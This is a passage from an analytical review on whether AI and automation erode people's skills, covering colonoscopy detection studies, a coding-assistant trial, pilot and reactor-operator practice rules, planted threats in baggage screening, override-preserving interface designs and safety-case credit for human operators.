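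Unrecorded differences between the two periods are a bigger worry. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the tool. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined. They also had no data on how long doctors spent searching, so they could not check whether doctors worked faster because the clinics were busier.

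With the tool switched on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, although that gap could be due to chance. An earlier randomised trial had found that this tool increases detection by about 20%, so if nothing else had changed, the doctors should have reached about 34% with it. They fell about a quarter short of that, and about a fifth short of their old rate when they worked without it. Different patients, a heavier workload, or doctors who had begun to search less carefully even with the tool on would explain both shortfalls. The shortfall with the tool is harder to explain if the doctors had lost only the ability to manage without it.

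The same figures lead Budzyń and colleagues to suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the tool's benefit, because doctors in those trials also used the tool on other patients and may have done worse than usual without it. If so, 34% was not a realistic target.

The fall was also uneven. Five women performed about a quarter of the examinations without the tool, and their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest at the start. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones, which may explain why the best performers' rates fell most, but it does not readily explain why the overall average fell.

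The missed adenomas may not have been the most dangerous kind. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, and the doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. But these lesions were so rare that the study could have detected only a very large change.

The journal later published several letters about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may move their attention elsewhere when a tool reliably handles part of the job. An endoscopist might spend less time scanning each frame for polyps and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish figures show no compensating gain, since detection with the tool on was no better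 than before the tool was introduced.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the result a signal, its term for evidence from a single study or from a design that leaves other explanations open.

### No clear fall in Norway or Japan

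Mori also helped to run the next study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), so the two results do not come from rival research groups. The study followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

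Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. They expected the tool to raise this rate and the improvement to last after the tool was removed. With the tool, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% for inexperienced doctors. It did not rise for experienced doctors, whose rate was 28.3% without the tool and 26.7% with it.

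The next table compares examinations that doctors did without the tool, before and after they had used it. The odds of a find are the chance of finding something divided by the chance of finding nothing. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds fell.

| Doctors | What counted as a find | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | An adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
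| Norway, 6 experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Neither Norwegian change is statistically significant, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors had neither lost nor gained skill. But the confidence intervals are wide. An odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall from about 28% to 24%, is compatible with both the Polish result and the result for experienced Norwegian doctors. A simple test of the difference between those two results' odds ratios gives a p-value of about .07, so the apparent disagreement between the countries could be due to chance.

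The rate among inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because of a change in which doctors did the examinations. Three of the doctors with the lowest rates did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their first-phase rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03 allows for these differences between doctors. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining experience over about two years, which could have hidden a loss caused by the tool.

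The two studies also measured different things. The Polish study counted adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres, but the Norwegian study did not. Such tools mostly help doctors find small polyps. If the Polish doctors had begun to overlook tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure could have missed the same change.

It also matters whether the doctors relied on the tool. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about it, and some endoscopists found its sound alert disturbing. A doctor who pays little attention to the tool's boxes still searches unaided, so there is no reason to expect her to get worse without them. The Norwegian result is therefore weak evidence about experienced doctors who depend on such a tool.

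Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors worked without the tool on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps regular use makes people search less carefully, and the effect disappears once they stop. But the Norwegian study had no unaided examinations from the period when the doctors were using the tool, so it cannot show that their unaided performance fell during that period and later recovered.

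A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in this respect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had installed a tool in half of its examination rooms, so doctors alternated between working with and without it. The three-year study compared 2,356 examinations with the tool and 2,356 without it, matched for patient characteristics. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

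Okumura and colleagues found that doctors did not perform worse in examinations without the tool. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tool arrived continued to improve without it, while the others showed no significant change. This is evidence that using a tool on some days does not inevitably make people worse on the days without it.

However, the Japanese study also lacked a comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. Over three years, doctors might have improved for other reasons and improved even more without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the results, points out that developers of the tool were on the research team and that the study covered one centre. (The editorial also says that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 of those doctors were highly experienced.)

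In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the tool but only 16 with it. They suggest that the boxes may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answer that the cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, too large for the tool to make much difference, so the two groups of patients had probably differed in some way that the matching missed. If they are right, the same hidden differences could also have masked a decline in skill, which makes their study less reassuring.

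### People who learn with the machine

Endoscopists with decades of experience could lose skills they already have, while trainees who start with the tool may never develop them, a risk known as never-skilling. Early training matters because endoscopists' detection rates seldom improve after it.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists at one Polish centre. Three had trained with the same tool that Budzyń's clinics used, and three without it. All had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The comparison covered the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor performed without the tool after training.

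When working without the tool, the doctors who had trained with it did better than the other group. They found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3%. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%). They appeared to spend about a minute longer searching, although the times were missing for 38% of the examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the doctors had learned to inspect the bowel thoroughly from frequent alerts, including false ones.

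The study includes 6,000 examinations, but only six endoscopists, which makes it a very small study of the effect of training. The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, does not account for this. If endoscopists' individual rates typically differ from the average by 5 points, which is modest given that one study of trainees found rates from 14% to 36%, two randomly chosen groups of three would typically differ by about 4 points by chance. These doctors were also not randomly assigned, their mentors may have taught them differently, and nobody had recorded their detection rates during training. The result is a reason to doubt that learning with a tool always does harm, but it is not good evidence that learning with one helps.

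*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers. The engineers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and half could use an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group that had the assistant averaged 50%, and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

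The gap was largest on questions about debugging, finding out why a program doesn't work. The engineers without AI had run into more errors, and fixing them probably taught them how the library behaves. This matters for overriding an AI, because a programmer who supervises one needs to recognise and explain faulty code more than she needs to write code herself.

Some engineers learned well with AI. Those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions tended to score higher than those who let it write the program. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The groups were also very small.

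Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant and so had no obvious commercial reason to want this result. Random assignment also makes the trial stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the colonoscopy studies. But it measured how much people learned in one short session, and none of them had the skill beforehand. It does not show whether an engineer who already knows a library forgets it while an AI writes the code, or whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of ordinary work.

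The difference between the trainee endoscopists and the engineers may depend on how much work the machine left them. A detection tool draws a box, but the trainee still steers the camera, decides whether the box contains a polyp and removes it, with a supervisor watching. When an AI writes the program, a learner can skip the work that would teach her something. The newer accountants at the firm that lost its software were in much the same position as the engineers. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors fell between these two groups. They found more polyps with the tool but showed no clear sign of having learned from it.

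In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues repeatedly tested 67 people over four weeks on whether news headlines with images were real or fake. Participants discussed their answers with an AI system, then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15.3%.

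This looks like a loss of skill, because the participants became worse at something they could do at the start. But they all used the AI, so the researchers could not compare them with people who had spent the month judging news alone. Perhaps they were bored by the fourth week, or had started leaving the hard thinking to the part of each session when the AI would help.

### Lost skill, lower effort or different cases

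A fall in unaided performance can have three explanations. An endoscopist may have lost skill, so that she searches as carefully as before but no longer recognises a flat, pale polyp. She may still have the skill but make less effort because she is used to a tool that catches what she overlooks. Or her patients may have changed, so that she would find fewer polyps even with the same skill and effort as before.

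These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | After the tool has gone for good | Searching the same recordings as before, in a test | Colleagues who never had the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Slow recovery, with practice | Worse than before | No fall |
| Lower effort | Quick recovery | As good as before | No fall |
| Different cases | No recovery unless the cases change back | As good as before | The same fall |

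Lost skill is the least likely explanation for the Polish result. These doctors had decades of experience, and their performance fell within about three months. They also did nearly half of their examinations in the second period without the tool, so they stayed in practice. Airline pilots kept most of their basic flying skills through years in which the autopilot did far more of the work. Although the Polish study has "deskilling" in its title, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without the tool, which mainly describes lower effort.

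Some experiments make it plausible that people put in less effort. Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when a tool was running. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors start looking for the boxes instead of polyps. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected computer support. But Troya's team measured this effect with the tool on, and nobody has shown that the same doctors still look around less on days without it.

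There is a serious possibility that the cases in the Polish study changed partway through, because the screening programme closed in the middle of it. The season also changed from autumn to winter. The study had no comparison group of doctors at the same clinics who never used the tool, so it is unclear how much of the decline was unrelated to the tool.

Researchers could separate the three explanations by randomly assigning doctors, rather than patients, to work with or without a tool for six months. Every doctor would search the same set of recorded examinations before and after this period, which would reveal a loss of skill even if the patients had changed. The researchers would also time ordinary examinations and track the doctors' eye movements to check for lower effort. They would then remove the tool and see how quickly any difference disappeared. Budzyń and colleagues propose a similar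 randomised crossover trial, in which each doctor works under both conditions in a random order.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, such a trial would need about 820 examinations in each group, and more in practice because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. With only six doctors in each group, researchers could include thousands of patients and still mistake the habits of one or two doctors for an effect of the tool.

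What a hospital should do depends on which explanation is correct. If the doctors have lost skill, warning them that the tool is out of service will not be enough, and they will need to practise. If they are making less effort, a warning may solve the problem at once, but it cannot help when the tool is running and misses a polyp, because nobody knows to give one. If only the patients have changed, the doctors can override the tool as well as they ever could.

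### How far the results reach

Most of these studies cover short periods. The Polish doctors had used the tool for about three months, the people judging news had used theirs for four weeks, and the engineers had a single session. The Japanese study lasted three years, which is still a small part of a medical career. Mengelkoch's trainee pilots lost procedural knowledge in four months without practice, but many users of advisers still practise part of the task every day. Their skills could therefore decline more slowly, over years, and these studies would have been too short to detect it.

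The studies also cover few kinds of work. Colonoscopy suits this research because doctors alternate between working with and without a tool and get a measurable result each time. A doctor who uses a tool to choose treatments may never work without it, and it can take years to find out whether her choices were good. Looking for polyps is also a visual search task, so the results may not apply to jobs that depend on reasoning, such as explaining why a plant's readings disagree.

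Most of the tools were also old or limited. The colonoscopy systems mark a spot on a screen, and the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study answered questions in a chat window. Newer AI agents can plan, write and test a program while the engineer does something else. An engineer who works this way gets much less practice than an endoscopist using a colonoscopy system. The results for older tools could therefore underestimate the loss of skill, though nobody has yet shown that they do.

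Bainbridge's concern about a second generation of supervisors also remains untested. Orzeszko's trainees learned with the tool, but European guidelines had already defined the skills they needed, and their supervisors had probably trained without it. A fair test would have to follow doctors whose teachers had also relied on such tools throughout training.

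## Whether practice and interface design can preserve the ability to override

An employer worried about fading skills can make people practise without the machine, or choose a machine that keeps them thinking while they use it. Bainbridge suggested versions of both. Regulators, airports and researchers have since tried several such measures, but most restore people's ability to do only one or two of the steps in an override.

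### Practice that regulators ask for

In January 2013 the FAA sent airlines a safety alert encouraging them to let pilots fly by hand, both in service and in training. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports on auditors' visits to nine airlines picked at random from 81. Only two of the nine analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it told pilots to "fly the aircraft with the highest level of automation" and to save hand-flying for "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

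None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly by hand. Proficiency tests also allowed automation, and one examiner told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid mistakes while being graded. A pilot could therefore pass without flying much by hand.

Airlines gave even less attention to monitoring. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned it, although a 1994 NTSB study had found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. The auditors asked the FAA to develop measures airlines could use to evaluate monitoring. The agency agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but would not accept such measures as the basis for training.

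The FAA had also issued a binding rule in 2013 that gave airlines until 2019 to add simulator training in hand-flown arrivals and departures, stall recovery and loss of reliable airspeed. The audit came before that deadline and covered few airlines, so it can't show how much practice pilots get now. But it suggests that encouragement alone achieved little, and that the regulator could not tell whether it had worked.

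Other rules set a minimum amount of practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes how a US reactor operator keeps an active licence by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

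These minimums are easy to enforce, but they mostly measure attendance. An operator can stay familiar with the plant over seven quiet shifts without having to diagnose a fault, and a pilot may fly by hand for only a few minutes across three landings. Reactor operators must also practise specified emergencies and pass an operating test every year, which is closer to what they would have to do in an override.

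Hand-flying also gives pilots little practice in navigation or fault-finding if the computer still tracks the route and warns of faults. It probably helps them control the aircraft precisely, since Ebbatson and Haslbeck both linked precision to recent practice. But Casner and colleagues found that pilots retained this skill better than navigation and fault-finding.

### Drills and surprises

Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, had earlier tested emergency training by putting 18 Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 responded correctly when an emergency unfolded as it did in training, but that pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergency came in an unfamiliar form.

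A predictable drill doesn't train operators to notice or diagnose a fault. If the instructor announces an engine failure, the pilot can go straight to the response. After enough repetitions he may respond perfectly to the announcement and still be slow to recognise a failing engine. In process plants, most failed overrides go wrong while the operator is still noticing or diagnosing the problem.

Dutch researchers tested whether less predictable practice works better. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour learning to handle engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft that most did not usually fly. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times. The others knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing. Afterwards, all 20 took off from a new airport, and one engine gradually lost power before the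 rudder became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice.

This is a large difference, but the test came right after the practice, and nobody checked how long the benefit lasted. The varied group was no faster at identifying the failing engine (22 seconds on average, against about 21). Its pilots did better afterward, in how they used speed and thrust, apparently because they understood the problem better.

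The researchers also gave both groups a fault that neither had practised, an airspeed reading that drifted below the true speed. Pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds to identify it and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no good evidence that surprise training helps with every kind of surprise.

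Varied practice cannot cover a fault that nobody has thought of, but it may help if handling the fault depends on a principle the trainee has learned, such as keeping enough speed to control the aircraft. Pilots also get some practice from real malfunctions, which the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a US government research centre, found they meet regularly in normal flights, though these familiar faults are unlikely to be the ones that baffle them.

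### Planted threats

Airport baggage screeners search for weapons they almost never find. To keep them alert, many X-ray systems project a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system displays a message that the threat was fictional and removes the picture so that she can check the real bag. It also notifies her if she misses the picture.

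The reason for projecting threats comes from experiments on rare targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Projected threats make targets more common and give the screener immediate feedback, which she would otherwise rarely get.

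In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect in experienced radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast screening clinic. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

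The experiment shows that planted cases can measure how well people perform in ordinary work. It doesn't show that planting a few cases improves performance, because the researchers deliberately added them too slowly to make cancer noticeably more common. A clinic that wanted to improve performance this way would need many more. If 5 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, raising the share to 5% would take about 47 planted cancers for every 1,000 real mammograms, or nearly 5% more reading.

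False alarms would probably increase as well. In later experiments, Wolfe and others found that rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target and has less effect on how well they can distinguish one. Planted threats can make a screener more willing to open a bag, but they may not help her recognise a weapon she has never seen. It is also hard to measure how much projection improves the detection of real bombs, because screeners see so few.

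Bainbridge warned against faking machine failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the machine. Baggage screening avoids this problem because a planted gun is something the screener is there to find, and finding it gives her no reason to think the X-ray machine is broken.

Testing whether a radiologist can overrule advisory software is harder, because the hospital needs scans that the software gets wrong. It would be better to reuse old scans that the software misread than to make it display false answers, which Bainbridge warned against. Even then, the radiologist would see more errors than the software normally makes, and might start rejecting good advice. The hospital should tell her the software's real error rate and reveal each planted case as soon as she has answered.

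Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose but have not tested planting known errors in the output of AI agents. If a reviewer misses them, the employer could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her. However, a planted bug that she misses could end up in working software unless something reliably removes it. Baggage screening largely avoids this risk because the X-ray system can delete the fictional guns it shows to screeners.

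How often errors are planted also matters. In Dissanayake's experiment, programmers seemed to lose their extra alertness after a single correct task. If that result holds up, planting one error a month would measure how well reviewers check but would hardly change how they work.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A radiologist who records her own reading before seeing the software's answer can practise on every scan without depriving any patient of the software's help. Medical educators have begun to recommend the same order. An article from AAMC, which represents American medical schools, describes guidance that students should think for themselves first and check AI second.

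In Pesapane's mammography experiment, however, radiologists followed about a third of the wrong ratings whichever came first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had more success in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 people chose substitute ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants had to decide before they saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, some had to ask for it and some had to wait for it. Overall, people accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

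Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance most. A hospital that chooses software by its doctors' preferences may therefore reject the version that protects patients better. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than they helped others.

Deciding first may also build less skill than expected. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments on similar food choices. When people saw a recommendation and an explanation before deciding, they made better choices but learned nothing measurable. The same happened when they chose first and saw the advice afterwards. They learned only in the third experiment, where the AI gave them relevant information but no recommendation, and they had to work out the answer themselves.

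These were short experiments with members of the public, and gaining new knowledge is different from keeping an expert's skill. Still, they give reason to doubt that deciding before seeing the advice is always useful practice, because someone who knows the answer is about to appear may not try very hard. An adviser that supplies evidence without a verdict looks more promising, but no long trial has tested whether it preserves professionals' unaided performance.

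### Explanations and withheld answers

Most AI advisers give a verdict, and designers often add an explanation, hoping people will notice when the verdict is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

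Showing people how a model works can also backfire. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model calculated its prices were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suggest a reason for the mixed results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They asked 731 people to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. This fits the medical experiments described earlier, in which heatmaps made radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice but written reasoning did not. A radiologist can see at a glance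 that a heatmap is misplaced, but checking a page of diagnostic reasoning can take as long as making the diagnosis.

Advisory software can also withhold its answer when its confidence is low. Suppose the software reads 11,000 scans a year and gets 110 wrong. It withholds its answer on the 550 scans where its confidence is lowest, which include 80 of the errors. The radiologist now reads more than ten difficult scans a week on her own, which is useful practice. But the other 30 errors are among the 10,450 answers she still sees, a rate of about one in 350. She has less reason than before to doubt them, so those errors become even harder to catch.

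People also need to know why the system gives no answer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) had people judge whether wildlife camera photographs showed animals. Participants did better on the difficult photographs when they were told that the system was leaving the decision to them and weren't shown its guess.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) designed a system that decides whether to rely on software or hand a case to a clinician. On past British breast screening records, it would have reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. The calculation uses decisions that clinicians made while reading ordinary caseloads, and they might do better or worse if the system sent them only the hard cases.

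### Measuring the ability to check

An employer can't tell whether any of these remedies work from how well people perform with the machine on. Gan and Gan propose regular tests in which people look for known errors without the machine's help. The test must count false alarms as well as detections, since someone who flags everything will catch every error. A standard measure combines the two:

d′ = z(share of errors detected) − z(share of correct cases wrongly flagged)

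Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. Reviewers who detect half of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of the correct cases have a d′ of 1.645. If they detect 91.1% of the errors with the machine's help and still wrongly flag 5% of the correct cases, their d′ is 2.993.

In Gan and Gan's model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add up. The machine therefore contributes 2.993² − 1.645², or about 6.25, and the people contribute about 2.7. The employer can test the machine alone on the same cases. If its squared d′ is well above 6.25, people may be ignoring useful advice or deferring to wrong advice, or its advice may overlap with what they already knew.

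Such tests measure skill only roughly. With 100 errors and 100 correct cases, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%, a measured detection rate of 50% would be consistent with a true rate from about 31% to 69%. An annual test of this size would reveal a large drop in skill but could easily miss a gradual decline.

Gan and Gan also calculate how much skill an organisation needs in reserve. Suppose its reviewers lose 10% of their capability each month without practice, and new training takes four months to have an effect. When the machine fails, their capability must be about 37% above the minimum required, because three months of decline leave only 0.9³, or 73%, of what they had. Retraining people only after the machine fails cannot protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect.

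The simulations also show why an employer might let the reserve run down. In one, an organisation with a modest checking machine detects 86.8% of errors while the machine works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a much better machine, it detects 99.3% while the machine works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because routine practice no longer seems worth its cost. The organisation in the model bears the full cost of its errors, so careless management isn't needed to produce this result. The result does depend on the model's assumptions, which no real organisation has supplied data to test.

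To prevent this, Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the amount of practice on the required detection rate rather than on a fixed number of hours.

Mitchell and colleagues propose warning signs that an employer could collect more easily, from ordinary work. Reviewers may be paying less attention if they spend less time on each case but approve just as many, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, since a reviewer may also speed up as she gets better at the job. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without checking any better.

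### The cost of practising without the machine

Nobody appears to have measured how many patients or passengers come to harm because a professional was practising without the machine. For colonoscopy, a rough calculation can estimate how many patients would have adenomas missed. Suppose an endoscopist finds adenomas in 28.4% of patients without a tool and 34.1% with it, the improvement implied by an earlier trial of the Polish clinics' tool. If she performs 1,000 examinations a year and switches the tool off for 100 of them, she will find no adenoma in about six patients in whom she would have found one with the tool.

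If the tool breaks down for only ten examinations a year, better unaided skill in those ten cannot make up for six missed patients. The practice is worthwhile only if it also makes her better when the tool is on, for example at spotting polyps that it fails to mark. An improvement of a little over 0.6 percentage points in the other 900 examinations would be enough, but nobody has shown that practice produces even that much. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without the tool, and their unaided detection rate still fell.

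Clinicians can practise on recorded examinations or old scans without affecting any patient's care. Recordings can preserve an endoscopist's ability to recognise a flat polyp, though they cannot teach her to steer the camera. Simulators let airline pilots practise without endangering passengers, and the airline pays for them. Hand-flying with passengers on board is probably reasonable in good weather with an alert colleague, but much less so on a difficult approach, when a mistake leaves little time to recover.

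Some skills may not be worth preserving. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many such complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, and he does not claim it holds for every complication. Patients who needed open surgery during those years still needed a surgeon who could do it, so a hospital should keep a skill until it has a tested replacement.

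Practice does not have to maintain every operator's skill. A hospital could have a few radiologists regularly read scans unaided and take over when the software fails. This costs less than training the whole department, but it works only if those few can handle all the scans and the failure is obvious, because they cannot help when their colleagues accept a wrong answer without question.

### Which steps the remedies restore

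| Step of an override | What may restore it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | Frequent planted cases | Good that rare targets are easier to miss, little on catching an adviser's errors |
| Work out what it is | Varied, unannounced faults in a simulator | Promising for related faults, none for unforeseen ones |
| Decide not to follow the machine | Judging first, explanations that are quick to check | Mixed |
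| Know what to do instead | Hand-flying, unaided cases, drills | Fairly good for precise control, weaker for reasoning |
| Do it in time | Repeated drills | Good when the emergency looks like the drill |
| Have authority and working controls | None of these | A matter for managers and designers |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that no single one of these remedies is enough, but an employer can combine several. They also want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. This may do more for a radiologist's willingness to disagree than another training course, because her targets don't leave time for careful checks.

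However well trained she is, an operator needs the kind of feedback Norman argued for to know what the process has been doing during her shift. Designers must also have foreseen what she would need to see. Even with training and good feedback, the reactor operator still has only two minutes. If she needs three, the alarm will have to come earlier or the reactor will have to shut down automatically.

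## How much protection a safety case can claim from the operator

A hospital that buys software for reading head scans has to decide how far its safety case may rely on the radiologist who checks the results. If she catches nine in ten of the software's dangerous errors, she cuts the harm from them to a tenth, and the hospital can claim a safety credit of a factor of ten. But her miss rate may change after a few years of working with the software, and so may her ability to read scans when it is out of service. A simple formula includes both:

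yearly harm = (adviser's dangerous errors × chance that the operator misses one) + (cases handled while the adviser is unavailable × operator's unaided error rate)

### A better adviser and a weaker operator

In a hypothetical example, a hospital replaces its adviser with one that makes a tenth as many dangerous errors. The radiologist now encounters errors so rarely that she misses half of them, and she has become worse at reading scans alone.

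| | Old adviser | Better adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's dangerous errors a year | 20 | 2 |
| Share that the radiologist misses | 10% | 50% |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 1 |
| Scans read during outages | 110 | 110 |
| Her unaided error rate | 2% | 4% |
| Errors during outages | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Total | 4.2 | 5.4 |

While the software is running, the better adviser halves the harm, even though the radiologist catches a much smaller share of its errors. But a safety case that still assumed the old 10% miss rate would claim that only 0.2 errors a year get through, when the true figure is 1.

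The outages reverse the result. The better adviser prevents one error a year while it works, but the radiologist makes 2.2 more errors during outages, so the total rises from 4.2 to 5.4 errors a year. The two systems would be equally safe if 50 scans a year fell during outages, which is about 40 hours of downtime for a hospital that reads 11,000 scans a year at a steady rate. With less downtime than that, the hospital is safer with the better adviser and the weaker radiologist.

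The size of the improvement matters too. Even if the radiologist caught none of the better adviser's errors, only two would get through, the same number as before. An adviser that made ten errors a year would be worse than the old one if she missed half of them, because five would get through.

In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checking machine missed 8.8% of errors over a long period, compared with 15.0% for the one with the most modest machine. But during interruptions, the organisation with the best machine missed 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other.

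The formula leaves out the harm a radiologist does when she overrides correct advice, which a full safety case would have to add. It also counts every error as equally harmful.

### The usual limit of a factor of ten

Engineers in process plants have conventions for crediting an operator who responds to an alarm. They start from the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protection fails when needed. The credit is one divided by this probability, so an operator who fails one time in ten gets a credit of ten.

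Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives this as the typical figure for a well-designed system. It accepts that an operator might fail as rarely as one time in 100, but only if the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps monitoring and reviewing them.

A company that claims more than a factor of ten must also meet stricter engineering standards. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, inspectors treat the alarm and the operator's response as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic shutdown. EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment, requires the whole function, including the operator's part, to fail less than one time in ten. A typical operator fails 10% of the time, so the function misses that target even if the sensor, alarm and valve never fail. If the equipment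 also fails 5% of the time, the whole function fails 14.5% of the time, and the company can claim a factor of only about seven.

The reactor operator in the earlier example fails about 26% of the time, so her credit is less than four. She would need to succeed at each of the six steps about 98.3% of the time to reach a credit of ten, and 99.8% of the time to reach 100.

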